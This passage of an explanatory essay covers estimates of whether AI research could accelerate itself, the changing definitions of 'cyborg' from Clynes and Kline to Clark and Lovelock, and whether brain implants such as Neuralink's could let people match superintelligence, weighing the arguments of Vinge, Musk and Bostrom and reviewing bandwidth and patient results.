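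The test measures how much more computing power companies used per researcher as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. In Whitfill and Wu's baseline model, σ is 2.58, which means a company would use about six times as much computing power per researcher if wages doubled relative to the price of computing. A value this high would make an explosion through software alone at least possible.

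In their other model, researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. Having ten times as many chips then doesn't help if the largest models have also become ten times as big. The estimate of σ here is about −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improved, so quickly that human researchers could have set one off by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

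Neither estimate is solid. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year with data. In one check on the baseline model, calculating the price of computing differently lowers σ to 0.89, below the dividing line. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for the computing power used in research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the frontier-experiments estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

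Chan and colleagues treat the question as open. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at this. But some ideas are useful only at a large scale. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, brings much larger gains with plenty of computing power than with little. Automated researchers might discover many algorithms like this without having enough chips to benefit from them.

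The supply of chips can also grow. Better AI brings in more revenue, which companies can spend on more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening. This loop is slower than the software loop because manufacturing chips and building data centres takes time.

### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also says that AI did 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Both figures come from the company itself, and the second deserves particular caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind it.

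Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't mean that research has become much faster. Suppose every project needs the same mix of tasks as before, and AI now does 26% of the work without taking any human time. If the staff put all the time they save into the remaining 74%, they will finish about 1.35 times as many projects. On the same assumptions, AI would have to do half of the work to double their output and 90% to increase it tenfold.

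Other evidence suggests that AI systems can do real research but have serious gaps. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than the company's human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. But GPT-6 Astra still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

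Estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. An influential 2025 study found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. In 2026, technical workers surveyed by METR estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview. Both 2026 estimates are people's impressions of their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

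They use the fourfold figure anyway, as a generous test of whether the loop can already sustain itself. By their calculation, that would require each extra point on the Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The newest Claude model they considered scored 16 points more than the one Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

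However, an average over 16 points may hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight points, it would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. They note OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used to run coding assistants grew a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that the company now finds them much more valuable.

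The threshold is uncertain too. The 15% figure assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples, which makes r equal to 1. But one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list is a tenfold efficiency improvement each year. If that is right and research effort only tripled, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so even the 9% estimate would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Better data on research effort would narrow this range, but AI companies have not published how much of their research budget they spend on running AI systems as researchers.

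## What makes something a cyborg?

The cyborg began as an answer to the problem of keeping human bodies alive in space, whereas an intelligence explosion, if one ever comes, will take place mostly in software and computer chips. Clynes and Kline compared an astronaut in a sealed cabin to a fish that takes a little water along so that it can live on land, and warned that "the bubble all too easily bursts". A cleverer fish, trained in biochemistry and engineering and equipped with a good laboratory, would design an instrument for breathing air. They thought people should likewise alter their bodies to suit space instead of taking an earthlike environment with them.

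Their boldest suggestion was to replace astronauts' breathing with a fuel cell running in reverse, which would break down carbon dioxide, remove the carbon and recirculate the oxygen. They also wanted to cool astronauts into something like hibernation on long flights, because a person uses about ten pounds of oxygen, fluid and food a day, or more than one and a half tonnes a year. Many of their other proposals were drugs to keep the crew awake, protect them from radiation or calm them down. According to *Space Agency* (Hester, 2024), an essay on the cyborg's origins, NASA commissioned an eight-month study of artificial organs, drugs and lowered body temperature, which came out in 1963.

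### The original definition

Clynes and Kline proposed the word for an "exogenously extended organizational complex functioning as an integrated homeostatic system unconsciously". Exogenous parts come from outside the organism. The "organizational complex" is the body and those parts together, so the cyborg is the whole astronaut, not the device inside him. Homeostasis is the way a body keeps conditions such as temperature and blood pressure steady, for example by sweating when it gets hot. In an integrated system, the added parts share this work with the nerves and glands, and they must do it unconsciously. An astronaut who controls a life-support machine by reading a dial and turning a valve isn't a cyborg, because he has to attend to the machine.

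Their clearest example is a control loop for blood pressure. The figures here are only illustrative.

1. A sensor measures the astronaut's systolic pressure, the peak pressure at each heartbeat. Suppose it is 135.
2. A controller compares this with a reference value that suits conditions in space, say 115. The difference is 20.
3. The difference sets the dose of a drug. Since the pressure is too high, a pump releases a vasodilator, which widens the blood vessels. If the pressure were too low, it would release an adrenergic drug, which acts like adrenaline.
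4. The sensor measures again. If the pressure has fallen to 120, the difference is only 5, and the pump cuts the dose.

Clynes and Kline acknowledged that someone would first have to determine the best blood pressure for each set of conditions. The body also already has its own loop, which might work against the artificial one. This may be why they also considered changing the reference values inside the brain.

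A photograph in Clynes and Kline's article shows a 220-gram rat with a small pump under its skin, and the caption calls the animal "one of the first Cyborgs". The pump, which S. Rose developed, works by osmosis. Water seeps through a membrane into a compartment of salt, which swells and squeezes a drug out of another compartment. Some of these pumps could deliver as little as 0.01 millilitres a day for 200 days. An early version weighed 15 grams, which for a 220-gram rat is like a 70-kilogram person carrying nearly five kilograms.

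The rat doesn't fit the definition very well. Its pump delivered a drug but sensed nothing, so there was no control loop. Clynes and Kline also wrote that a cyborg's added parts are meant to adapt it to new environments, and they don't mention a new environment for the rat. The caption suggests a looser definition, which only requires an artificial part to meet some of the body's needs without the organism's attention.

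Neither reading requires any increase in intelligence. Clynes and Kline only wanted to free the astronaut's mind from bodily upkeep, so they could have succeeded without making him more intelligent. The drugs for staying alert come closest to mental enhancement, but they were meant to extend normal functioning. Clynes still held this view decades later. He said in a 1995 interview that such changes alter a person's capacity for emotion no more "than riding a bicycle does", according to a *New York Times* article reposted on a mailing list.

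"Cyborgs and Space" did set a limit on the freedom it promised astronauts. An astronaut having a psychotic episode might refuse treatment, so the paper proposed that a crewmate or someone on earth be able to trigger an injection remotely. The technology meant to regulate his body without his attention could therefore also be used to medicate him without his consent.

### From astronauts to everyone

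Part-machine people appeared in fiction before the word "cyborg" existed. SF Encyclopedia's *Cyborgs* lists an 1839 satire by Edgar Allan Poe about an impressive-looking soldier who turns out to consist almost entirely of prosthetics. The entry divides fictional cyborgs into three kinds. Medical cyborgs have devices that replace lost parts, functional cyborgs have devices that suit them to a job such as piloting a spaceship, and adaptive cyborgs have been redesigned for an alien environment. Only the adaptive kind closely matches Clynes and Kline's proposal. Frederik Pohl's novel *Man Plus* (1976) has an adaptive cyborg, a man whom engineers rebuild to live on Mars. The television series *The Six Million Dollar Man* popularised the medical kind, with a hero whose replacement parts are better than the originals.

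Fiction also stretched the word to cover machines with some flesh. The Terminator of the 1984 film has living skin over a metal skeleton. In an interview on the fan site Terminator Files, Terry Dartnall says that "cyborg" now includes such creatures, but that the Terminator is really a robot. That seems right, because the machine works just as well after its skin burns off. An astronaut with an artificial lung, by contrast, is an organism that the device helps to keep alive.

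*A Cyborg Manifesto* (Haraway, 2016), first published in *Socialist Review* in 1985, turned the cyborg into a political image. Haraway describes the cyborg as "a hybrid of machine and organism" and argues that three boundaries had broken down by the late twentieth century. Language, tool use and social behaviour no longer clearly separated humans from animals. Machines had become so lively that it was hard to tell what had developed by itself from what somebody had designed. The line between physical and non-physical things had blurred because microelectronic devices were everywhere but too small to see.

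Haraway concluded that we are all "chimeras", or cyborgs. She mainly opposed politics based on a natural essence, such as the idea that being female automatically unites all women. She preferred coalitions of people who choose to work together despite their differences. Her example was the Livermore Action Group, an alliance against nuclear weapons whose members ranged from engineers and Christians to witches and Leninists. She knew that the cyborg came from military research, but thought it could be "unfaithful" to its origins.

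Haraway calls her essay an "ironic political myth" and counts everyone as a cyborg. Her concept is useful for questioning where the boundaries lie, but it can't distinguish a man with an artificial hip from anyone else.

James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis (that life and the earth regulate themselves as a single system), leaves the human body out of his definition of a cyborg. *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from his book *Novacene*, defines a cyborg as an organism that is as self-sufficient as a person but "made of engineered materials". Lovelock attributes this meaning to Clynes and Kline, although their cyborg always starts with a living human. He acknowledges that most people use the word for something part flesh and part machine.

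Lovelock expected his cyborgs to design and build themselves from existing AI systems and to become thousands, then millions, of times more intelligent than people. They might see us roughly as we see plants. He called them cyborgs to emphasise that they would be a product of Darwinian evolution, whereas Clynes and Kline had recommended their devices as a way to adapt people without changing their heredity. Lovelock is describing superintelligent machines, and calling them cyborgs mostly causes confusion.

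### Clark's natural-born cyborgs

In *Natural Born Cyborgs?* (2000), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Andy Clark says he is becoming more and more of a cyborg, although he has no implants, no pacemaker and not even glasses. He considers the combination of flesh and wires superficial. In his deeper sense, a cyborg is a thinking system spread across a brain and the tools it works with. On this view, people have been cyborgs for as long as they have had speech, writing and numbers.

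Clark's argument starts with the brain's weakness at long chains of logic. Brains are excellent at recognising patterns, such as a face or the rest of a song from its first few bars, but few people can multiply 667 by 999 in their heads by the usual method. With pen and paper, they can turn the problem into a series of easy steps, starting with 9 times 7, and write down the results as they go. The brain, hand and page together produce the answer, 666,333, and Clark thinks this larger system solves the problem, rather than the brain alone.

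Clark and Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* that tools can be parts of the mind. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination but only about 300 on the screen, including 200 to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to position it.

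Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates images as fast as the button does. Most people would call what the implant does thinking. If so, Clark and Chalmers argue, what the button does is thinking too, because the only obvious difference is that the button is outside the skull, and whether that matters is what is in dispute. But someone who is sure that pressing a button isn't thinking could use the same comparison to conclude that the implant is just a very convenient gadget. The example is good evidence that the two cases should be treated alike, but it doesn't settle whether both are thinking.

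Their other main example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. They list four features of the case that support this:

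- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He trusts it automatically when he finds it.
- He consciously accepted it at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure about the last feature, since people may be able to acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. *The Extended Mind* doesn't use these features to define a cyborg, but they do limit Clark's broader claim. For example, a library book that Otto consults once would not be part of his mind.

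Supporters of a rival view, embedded cognition, accept that people depend heavily on tools. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, they differ in denying that the tools are literally parts of the mind. To them, Otto is a man with a poor memory and a very useful notebook. Both views predict that he will walk to 53rd Street and be lost without his notes, so watching him can't show which is right. Clark and Chalmers reply that their description is simpler because it explains Otto's actions and Inga's in the same way.

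The obvious objection to calling tool users cyborgs is that it makes nearly everyone a cyborg. If a Roman merchant with an abacus is one, we can't use the word to describe what is new about a woman with electrodes in her brain.

Clark accepts that nearly everyone is a cyborg, and regards this as a discovery about human nature. Other animals don't build such varied tools for thinking, so he thinks building them is a large part of what makes people distinctive. In his sense of the word, people can also be cyborgs to different degrees. First Things' *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, a review of his later book, quotes him as saying that the human mind has spilled beyond the body since the first meaningful words, but is now "less and less in the head". He expects the boundary between users and tools to weaken further as tools learn to adapt to their users, because until now only users have adapted. In *Extending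 Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he applies the idea to AI, arguing that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems" and that recognising this should change how we see the threats and promises ahead.

This reply defends Clark's theory of the mind better than his use of the word "cyborg". Even if thinking extends into notebooks and phones, doctors would still need a name for people with devices in their bodies. *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface*, a review of the terms researchers use, notes that calling a project "cyborg" leads readers to ask about tissue compatibility and metabolic load. Those questions make sense for an implant but not for a notebook.

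### Some borderline cases

A modern pacemaker is close to what Clynes and Kline had in mind, and they even suggested using electric stimulation to regulate heart rate. The pacemaker senses the heart's electrical activity, waits a set time for the next beat and sends a pulse if none comes, without needing the wearer's attention. The earliest pacemakers, which came shortly before the word "cyborg", fired at a fixed rate and did not respond to the heart's activity.

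A closed-loop insulin pump matches their blood-pressure example almost step for step. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program compares the reading with a target, and the pump adjusts the flow of insulin. Many of these systems still need the user to enter meals, so the regulation is not yet fully unconscious. The pump usually sits outside the body, with a thin tube through the skin, but it still regulates blood glucose.

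A strict reading of Clynes and Kline's definition would exclude both patients, since they aren't adapting to a new environment, but the looser reading includes them. A cochlear implant is harder to include on either reading, because hearing isn't something the body keeps steady. It qualifies under the broader definition, which also covers artificial parts that help a living body function even if they don't regulate it.

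Neil Harbisson, an artist who was born completely colour-blind, has an antenna fixed to his skull. A sensor at its tip detects the colour in front of him, and a chip turns it into a vibration that he hears through the bone. The device also responds to some infrared and ultraviolet light, which nobody can see unaided. It gives him a new sense rather than replacing a lost one. However, it doesn't regulate any bodily function, so by Clynes and Kline's standard he is less of a cyborg than a diabetic with an insulin pump.

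On Clark's view, a smartphone could be part of its owner's mind, even though no amount of use makes it part of their body. According to *Enacting Media*, the theory allows an iPhone to count if it is reliable, trustworthy and accessible. The contacts list probably qualifies for many people, who look up numbers as automatically as Otto looks up addresses, but a news site they have never visited does not.

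Chatbots are a less clear case than Otto's notes. Many users consult one constantly, but its answers are often new, so the user can't have already accepted them as Otto had accepted his notes. A careful user also checks the answers instead of trusting them automatically. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) places work with such tools between creation that a person intends from within and processes that extend the mind with outside resources. Another approach, distributed cognition, avoids the question of what belongs to the user's mind. It looks at how people and tools divide the work, as *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* explains. Under this approach, a student and a chatbot could form a single system without the chatbot being part of the student.

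A humanoid robot has no living body for technology to extend, so looking human does not make it a cyborg. It could count as one only in Lovelock's sense, and only if it were as self-sufficient as an organism.

The table shows whether each device would make its user a cyborg. The last row shows whether the robot itself would be one. The Clynes and Kline column uses the looser reading.

| Case | Clynes and Kline | Living body with artificial components | Clark | Lovelock |
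|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern pacemaker | Yes | Yes | No, it does no thinking | No |
| Closed-loop insulin pump | Yes, apart from entering meals | Yes | No, it does no thinking | No |
| Cochlear implant | No | Yes | Perhaps, if processing sound counts as thinking | No |
| Harbisson's antenna | No | Yes | Perhaps, for the same reason | No |
| Smartphone | No | No | Yes, if the owner relies on it and trusts it | No |
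| Chatbot | No | No | Perhaps | No |
| Humanoid robot | No | No | No | Only if self-sufficient |

The pacemaker wearer and the insulin user are still cyborgs in Clark's sense, but only because they talk, write and use tools like everyone else.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. If microscopic machines replaced a thousand of them every second with devices that responded to signals exactly as the old cells did, replacing them all would take about two years and nine months. The patient would be a cyborg on the broader definition after the first second, because her living body would have artificial components that take part in its functioning. But if each device only matched the cell it replaced, she would be no more intelligent at the end than at the beginning.

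When the last neuron has been replaced, she still has a living body, so she is still a cyborg, though one with an entirely artificial brain. If surgeons had replaced her body first, she would have become a living brain in a machine, like many characters in early science-fiction magazines, and she would still have been a cyborg. Once both her brain and her body are artificial, no organism is left. The devices do what her particular brain would have done, so the result is an upload in a robot body.

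Whether that upload is still the same person is a separate question. Chalmers is more optimistic about surviving a gradual replacement than about surviving through a copy made all at once. Either way, she was a cyborg during the replacement, and the upload is not one.

If machines gradually replace a person's living parts, no single replacement clearly marks the point at which the person stops being a cyborg. Whether the living parts still help keep the whole system going is a better test than whether a single skin cell survives. A machine that keeps a patch of skin alive only for show is closer to the Terminator than to Clynes and Kline's astronaut.

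Clark's sense also seems to require an organism. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes his view that "cognition is organism centered even when it is not organism bound", then challenges it with "human-extended machine cognition", in which people would extend the thinking of a machine. Lovelock's sense does not require an organism. If the finished upload could maintain itself without human help, the patient might become a cyborg in his sense only after she had stopped being one in the other senses.

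## Can people joined to machines reach or match superintelligence?

Replacing a patient's neurons with devices that behaved exactly the same way would not make her more intelligent. To make her superintelligent, the devices would have to do something her neurons couldn't. People who hope for this make two claims that are easy to confuse. The enhancement claim is that people joined to machines could themselves become superintelligent. The keeping-pace claim is that joining with machines would let people keep up with a separate machine superintelligence.

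Suppose that by 2150 implants have made someone far more intelligent than any unaided human, but a data centre reached that level in 2050 and has kept improving. The enhancement claim would then be true, but the keeping-pace claim would be false. The keeping-pace claim also has a weaker version, in which people never match the machine but can still tell it what they want and check what it does. Much of the argument about implants concerns this weaker version, because that argument is mostly about how fast people and computers can communicate.

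### Vinge's case for starting with the brain

Vinge thought that intelligence amplification was very likely a much easier way to create superhuman minds than pure AI. An AI researcher has to find out what a mind is and then build all of it, while someone who extends a human mind starts with working eyesight, language and common sense, which Vinge considered the hardest parts. He cited two ideas from biology as conjectural precedent for starting something new by attaching it to something that already works. A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an add-on to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals, and Lynn Margulis had argued that partnerships between organisms are the great driving force of evolution.

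But improving a working system can be harder than building a new one, especially if nobody understands how the existing one works. Engineers achieved powered flight by building aeroplanes, not by modifying birds. Since 1993, AI systems with no biological parts have begun to solve research problems in mathematics, while no implant has made anyone a better mathematician.

Vinge's figures suggest why implants are difficult. He thought a link carrying 100 bits per second, the rate he had in mind for stroke patients, might not need precisely chosen neurons, because people could learn to use whichever ones the electrodes reached. Plugging into the optic nerve might give about a million bits per second, 10,000 times as much, but it would require detailed knowledge of how vision is wired and an enormous web of electrodes placed "with exquisite precision".

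Even this would only take over a path the brain already has. Vinge thought that adding a new high-speed path would be vastly harder, and that a grid of receivers placed in a fully formed brain "certainly won't do it". The grid might have to be in place while the brain was forming, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos. If he was right, people who were already adults when the technology arrived could not use the best version of it.

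Vinge had also hoped that amplification would be clearly safer than AI, but by the end of his essay he was sure only that it might give people more options. One of his reviewers pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from nothing might be kinder than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon". This comparison favours AI only if its builders can choose its motives and choose them well. People would at least know roughly what motives an enhanced human started with.

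### Musk's bandwidth argument

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to make brain implants, and he has defended its long-term purpose with a version of the keeping-pace claim. He argues that a superintelligent machine could send and receive information at enormous speed. People take in a lot through their eyes, but they can express ideas only by typing, talking or gesturing, at a few bits per second. For the machine, a conversation with a human would be so slow that it would be like talking to a tree. If an implant could read what people want directly from their brains, human wishes could continue to shape what the machine does.

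In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), Elon Musk predicted that Neuralink's users would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit in five years, "faster than any human could possibly communicate by typing, or speaking". He also expected implants to speed up communication between people if both had one.

An essay by Trent McConaghy, discussed in The Jim Rutt Show's *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism*, also presents brain-computer interfaces as "a pragmatic path to compete with artificial super intelligence". According to Inc. Russia, Sam Altman wrote in 2017 that people and machines might merge between 2025 and 2075, and he considered a merger the best case for human survival alongside superintelligent AI.

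One weakness in the argument is that faster communication doesn't close a gap in understanding. Someone who can't follow a proof won't follow it any better if it arrives at a megabit per second. Influence probably doesn't depend on bandwidth either. A prime minister can steer a civil service of hundreds of thousands with a few pages of decisions a day, because officials understand the decisions and mostly carry them out. Likewise, a superintelligence that understood people and wanted to help them could do a great deal with a short instruction, but a faster link would not make an indifferent one care what they wanted. The link would help most if the machine were willing but people couldn't explain themselves well enough in words.

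### Bostrom's objections

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that implants are unlikely to lead to superintelligence. He first noted that surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, and that the electrodes can move afterwards. He cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with electrodes deep in their brains did worse on verbal fluency, attention, colour naming and verbal memory than similar patients without electrodes. A healthy person would need a very large benefit to justify risks that a paralysed person might reasonably accept.

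Better technology could weaken this objection. Neuralink's electrodes sit in the outer layer of the brain, so the evidence from Parkinson's patients may not apply to them. On the last day of 2025, Musk promised "high-volume production" and almost entirely automated surgery during 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. He said the implant's threads would go through the dura, a membrane around the brain, so surgeons would no longer have to remove it.

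Bostrom's next objection is that healthy people already have excellent connections to computers. The retina can send nearly 10 million bits per second, ten times what Vinge guessed for the optic nerve, and the visual cortex is highly adapted to extracting meaning from this data. A screen can provide most of what an implant could offer a healthy person, at far less risk and expense. This is a good objection to sending information into the brain through an implant, but it is a weaker answer to Musk, who worries more about getting information out, because people's hands and mouths are far slower than their eyes.

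The most serious objection is that extra data would not make someone think or learn much faster unless an upgrade also reached the parts of the brain that make sense of the data, which are most of the brain. Bostrom concluded that the upgrade would have to be a "whole brain prosthesis", which is another name for artificial general intelligence. He argued that nobody would then need the surgery, because such a system could run just as well on a computer outside the skull.

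An intermediate case is still possible, in which an implant takes over a few jobs that brains do badly, such as arithmetic or remembering names, and leaves the rest to the brain. The combination would be better than either part alone as long as each did some things better than the other. As machines improve, though, there are fewer things the brain does better.

### Ten bits per second

In their survey *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister tried to measure how fast the brain processes information. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on bandwidth in brain-computer interfaces, they found that people typically type, move, perceive and memorise at around 10 bits per second, although these activities use very different senses, muscles and mental abilities.

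The rate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. A random letter would carry nearly five bits, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one. After "th", for instance, "e" is a good guess. Ten characters a second at one bit each gives 10 bits per second.

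Memory contests lead to a similar conclusion. A shuffled pack of cards can be in any of about 8 × 10^67 orders, so memorizing its order means taking in about 226 bits. A champion who does this in a little under 13 seconds absorbs about 18 bits per second. Slow fingers can't explain this rate, since the champion doesn't have to type anything. This suggests that the limit is in the brain and that a faster connection to a computer wouldn't remove it.

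If so, Musk's megabit link would be idle almost all the time. Someone who worked at 10 bits per second for sixteen hours would produce 576,000 bits, which the link could send in about 0.6 seconds. Zheng and Meister predicted, half in jest, that communicating in language through a Neuralink implant with a vast number of electrodes might eventually be about as fast as talking on the phone.

One reply is that their measure ignores most of what the brain does. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* explains that pressing the same key slightly harder, or blinking between keystrokes, doesn't count because it doesn't change the text. In a 2025 reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that people also control their bodies continuously, making fast corrections they aren't aware of. This is a good reason not to call 10 bits per second the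 speed of the brain, but it does little to support Musk's argument. An implant that transmitted every adjustment of its user's posture would send many more bits, but they would carry no more information about what the user wanted.

A better argument for brain implants is that people communicate slowly because they have to put their thoughts into words. Someone might need several minutes to describe a particular chair but only a moment to imagine it. Musk has predicted "conceptual telepathy", an exchange of thoughts without words, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026). Zheng and Meister's figures don't rule this out, because they come from tasks in which people choose among well-defined outcomes. But it's unclear how much detail a mental image contains. Many people who can picture a tiger can't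 count its stripes, and an implant can't transmit details that the user never imagined.

A researcher interviewed in the University of Pennsylvania's *What are the main challenges in connecting brains to devices?* argues that running everything through people won't work because "humans aren't very good at high bandwidth input/output". He prefers to have computers supply the information for high-level decisions and people give the commands.

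### What implants could do by late 2026

Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, got his implant in January 2024, eight years after an accident paralysed him from the neck down. A robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. He used to work a computer with a stick in his mouth. Now he moves a cursor by thinking about where it should go, and can browse, send messages and play video games. An AI turns his brain signals into cursor movements, but it doesn't do any of his thinking. Vance, in *The Merge*, describes him as having AI fused into his brain and calls him "the closest thing we have to a cyborg", though people with pacemakers became cyborgs long before him.

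Neuralink announced in January 2026 that it had 21 participants. By November it had more than 30, and said that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let it start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, warns that this is not approval of the implant, which remains investigational. Judged by the number of patients implanted, just over 30 in almost three years, Neuralink is also far from the high-volume production that Musk had promised for 2026.

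#### Moving a cursor

Researchers usually measure cursor control with a grid of squares that light up one at a time. Each correct click counts for log2(N − 1) bits, where N is the number of squares, and each wrong click cancels a correct one. On a grid of 900 squares, someone who clicked the right square every second would score about 9.8 bits per second.

In a 2017 Stanford study, three volunteers reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink says able-bodied people average 8 to 10 with a mouse. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French summary of the company's announcements, says several Neuralink participants have reached this range and one, Nick, passed 10 in his first week. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) also reports Nick's result, but says several participants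 have exceeded the range. Tesla Mag's claim seems safer, since both accounts give a figure above 10 only for Nick.

Arbaugh's record raises doubts about how much the number of electrodes matters. Many of his threads pulled back from the brain after the operation, but according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, he reached 9.51 bits per second on the 133rd day with only 15% of his electrodes active. More working electrodes would probably have helped, but he still matched an average mouse user, so practice and better software must have made up for much of the loss.

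#### Speaking and typing

Speech implants record the signals the brain sends towards the tongue and larynx when someone tries to talk. Software turns the signals into phonemes, the units of sound in a language, and then into words. A synthetic voice reads the words out. The user has to deliberately try to speak, so the device doesn't pick up stray thoughts.

The most thorough results come from the University of California, Davis, where surgeons implanted 256 electrodes in Casey Harrell, a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Impact Lab's *Breakthrough in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) reports 99.6% accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary on the first day and 90.2% with 125,000 words on the second. Accuracy later settled at 97.5% and stayed there for more than eight months after surgery, during which Harrell used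 the system for 248 hours. The system spoke his words in a voice modelled on recordings from before his illness, according to HotHardware's *Researchers Develop Brain-Computer Interface That Turns Inner Thoughts To Speech*.

Neuralink's speech trial has reported a higher speed, but the evidence is much weaker. One participant produced 75 words a minute with 5.8% errors in his first week, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), another iXBT report, which warns that this is an early result from one person. In March, Clubic's *Je parle avec mon esprit !* had reported that the company's system still took a few seconds to turn brain signals into speech.

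Other implants decode attempted finger movements. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes an academic system that identifies which key on an ordinary keyboard a paralysed person is trying to press. The faster of its two users got 1.6% of words wrong.

The table converts these speeds into bits, assuming five characters per word and one bit per character. It does not correct for errors, which would lower the implants' figures slightly.

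| Method | Words a minute | Bits per second, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Academic finger-typing implant | 22 | 1.8 |
| UC Davis speech implant | 32 | 2.7 |
| Neuralink finger typing, best result | 40 | 3.3 |
| Stanford speech implant, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 |
| Neuralink speech implant, one user | 75 | 6.3 |
| Fast typist | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary conversation | About 150 | 12.5 |

The fastest speech implant works at about half the speed of conversation. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims over 200 bits per second for the company's Connexus implant, more than 20 times Neuralink's initial results, but this figure comes from sheep. Paradromics played them tones and worked out from their brain activity which tones they had heard. The experiment shows how quickly the device can read a signal that comes from outside the brain, but it doesn't show that a person could decide what to say at 200 bits per second.

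#### How long the signal lasts

A permanent enhancement would have to work for decades, but most of Neuralink's participants have had their implants for less than two years. The company says that once it had dealt with the problem of retracting threads, the signal improved in 18 of the 20 participants who followed Arbaugh. It also says that the device has caused no serious adverse events.

One seven-year study was less encouraging. In 2015, researchers in Utrecht gave an implant to a woman with advanced ALS, and for more than three years it was her only means of communication. Its performance declined towards the end of the study, and she stopped using it at home in 2023. Impact Lab reports that the researchers found no technical fault, but scans showed that her brain had been shrinking. The cause was probably her disease, so a healthy user might do better, but an implant of this kind depends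 on the neurons it records from.

#### Merge Labs and ultrasound

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, hopes to reach many more neurons by using molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* reports that the company raised $252 million in seed funding, including an investment from OpenAI, and that it aims to combine biological and artificial intelligence. If its method worked, it would mostly remove Bostrom's objection about surgery, but not his objection about the brain's processing, which doesn't depend on how the signal gets through the skull.

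A product could be years or decades away, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*. The Ukrainian article also says Neuralink plans to start implanting healthy people by 2030. It says the FDA has approved Neuralink's device for blind people, but Tesla Mag reports that no health authority has approved any Neuralink device. UNIAN's account of the company's plans therefore needs caution too.

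### Restoring an ability and adding one

In nearly all of these results, people regained an ability they had lost. Harrell knew what he wanted to say before he had the implant, and his brain was already sending the right signals. The implant only had to carry them past the damage. To make him more intelligent, a device would have to supply ideas he would not otherwise have had. That probably means writing information into the brain in a form it can use, which none of the speech or cursor implants does.

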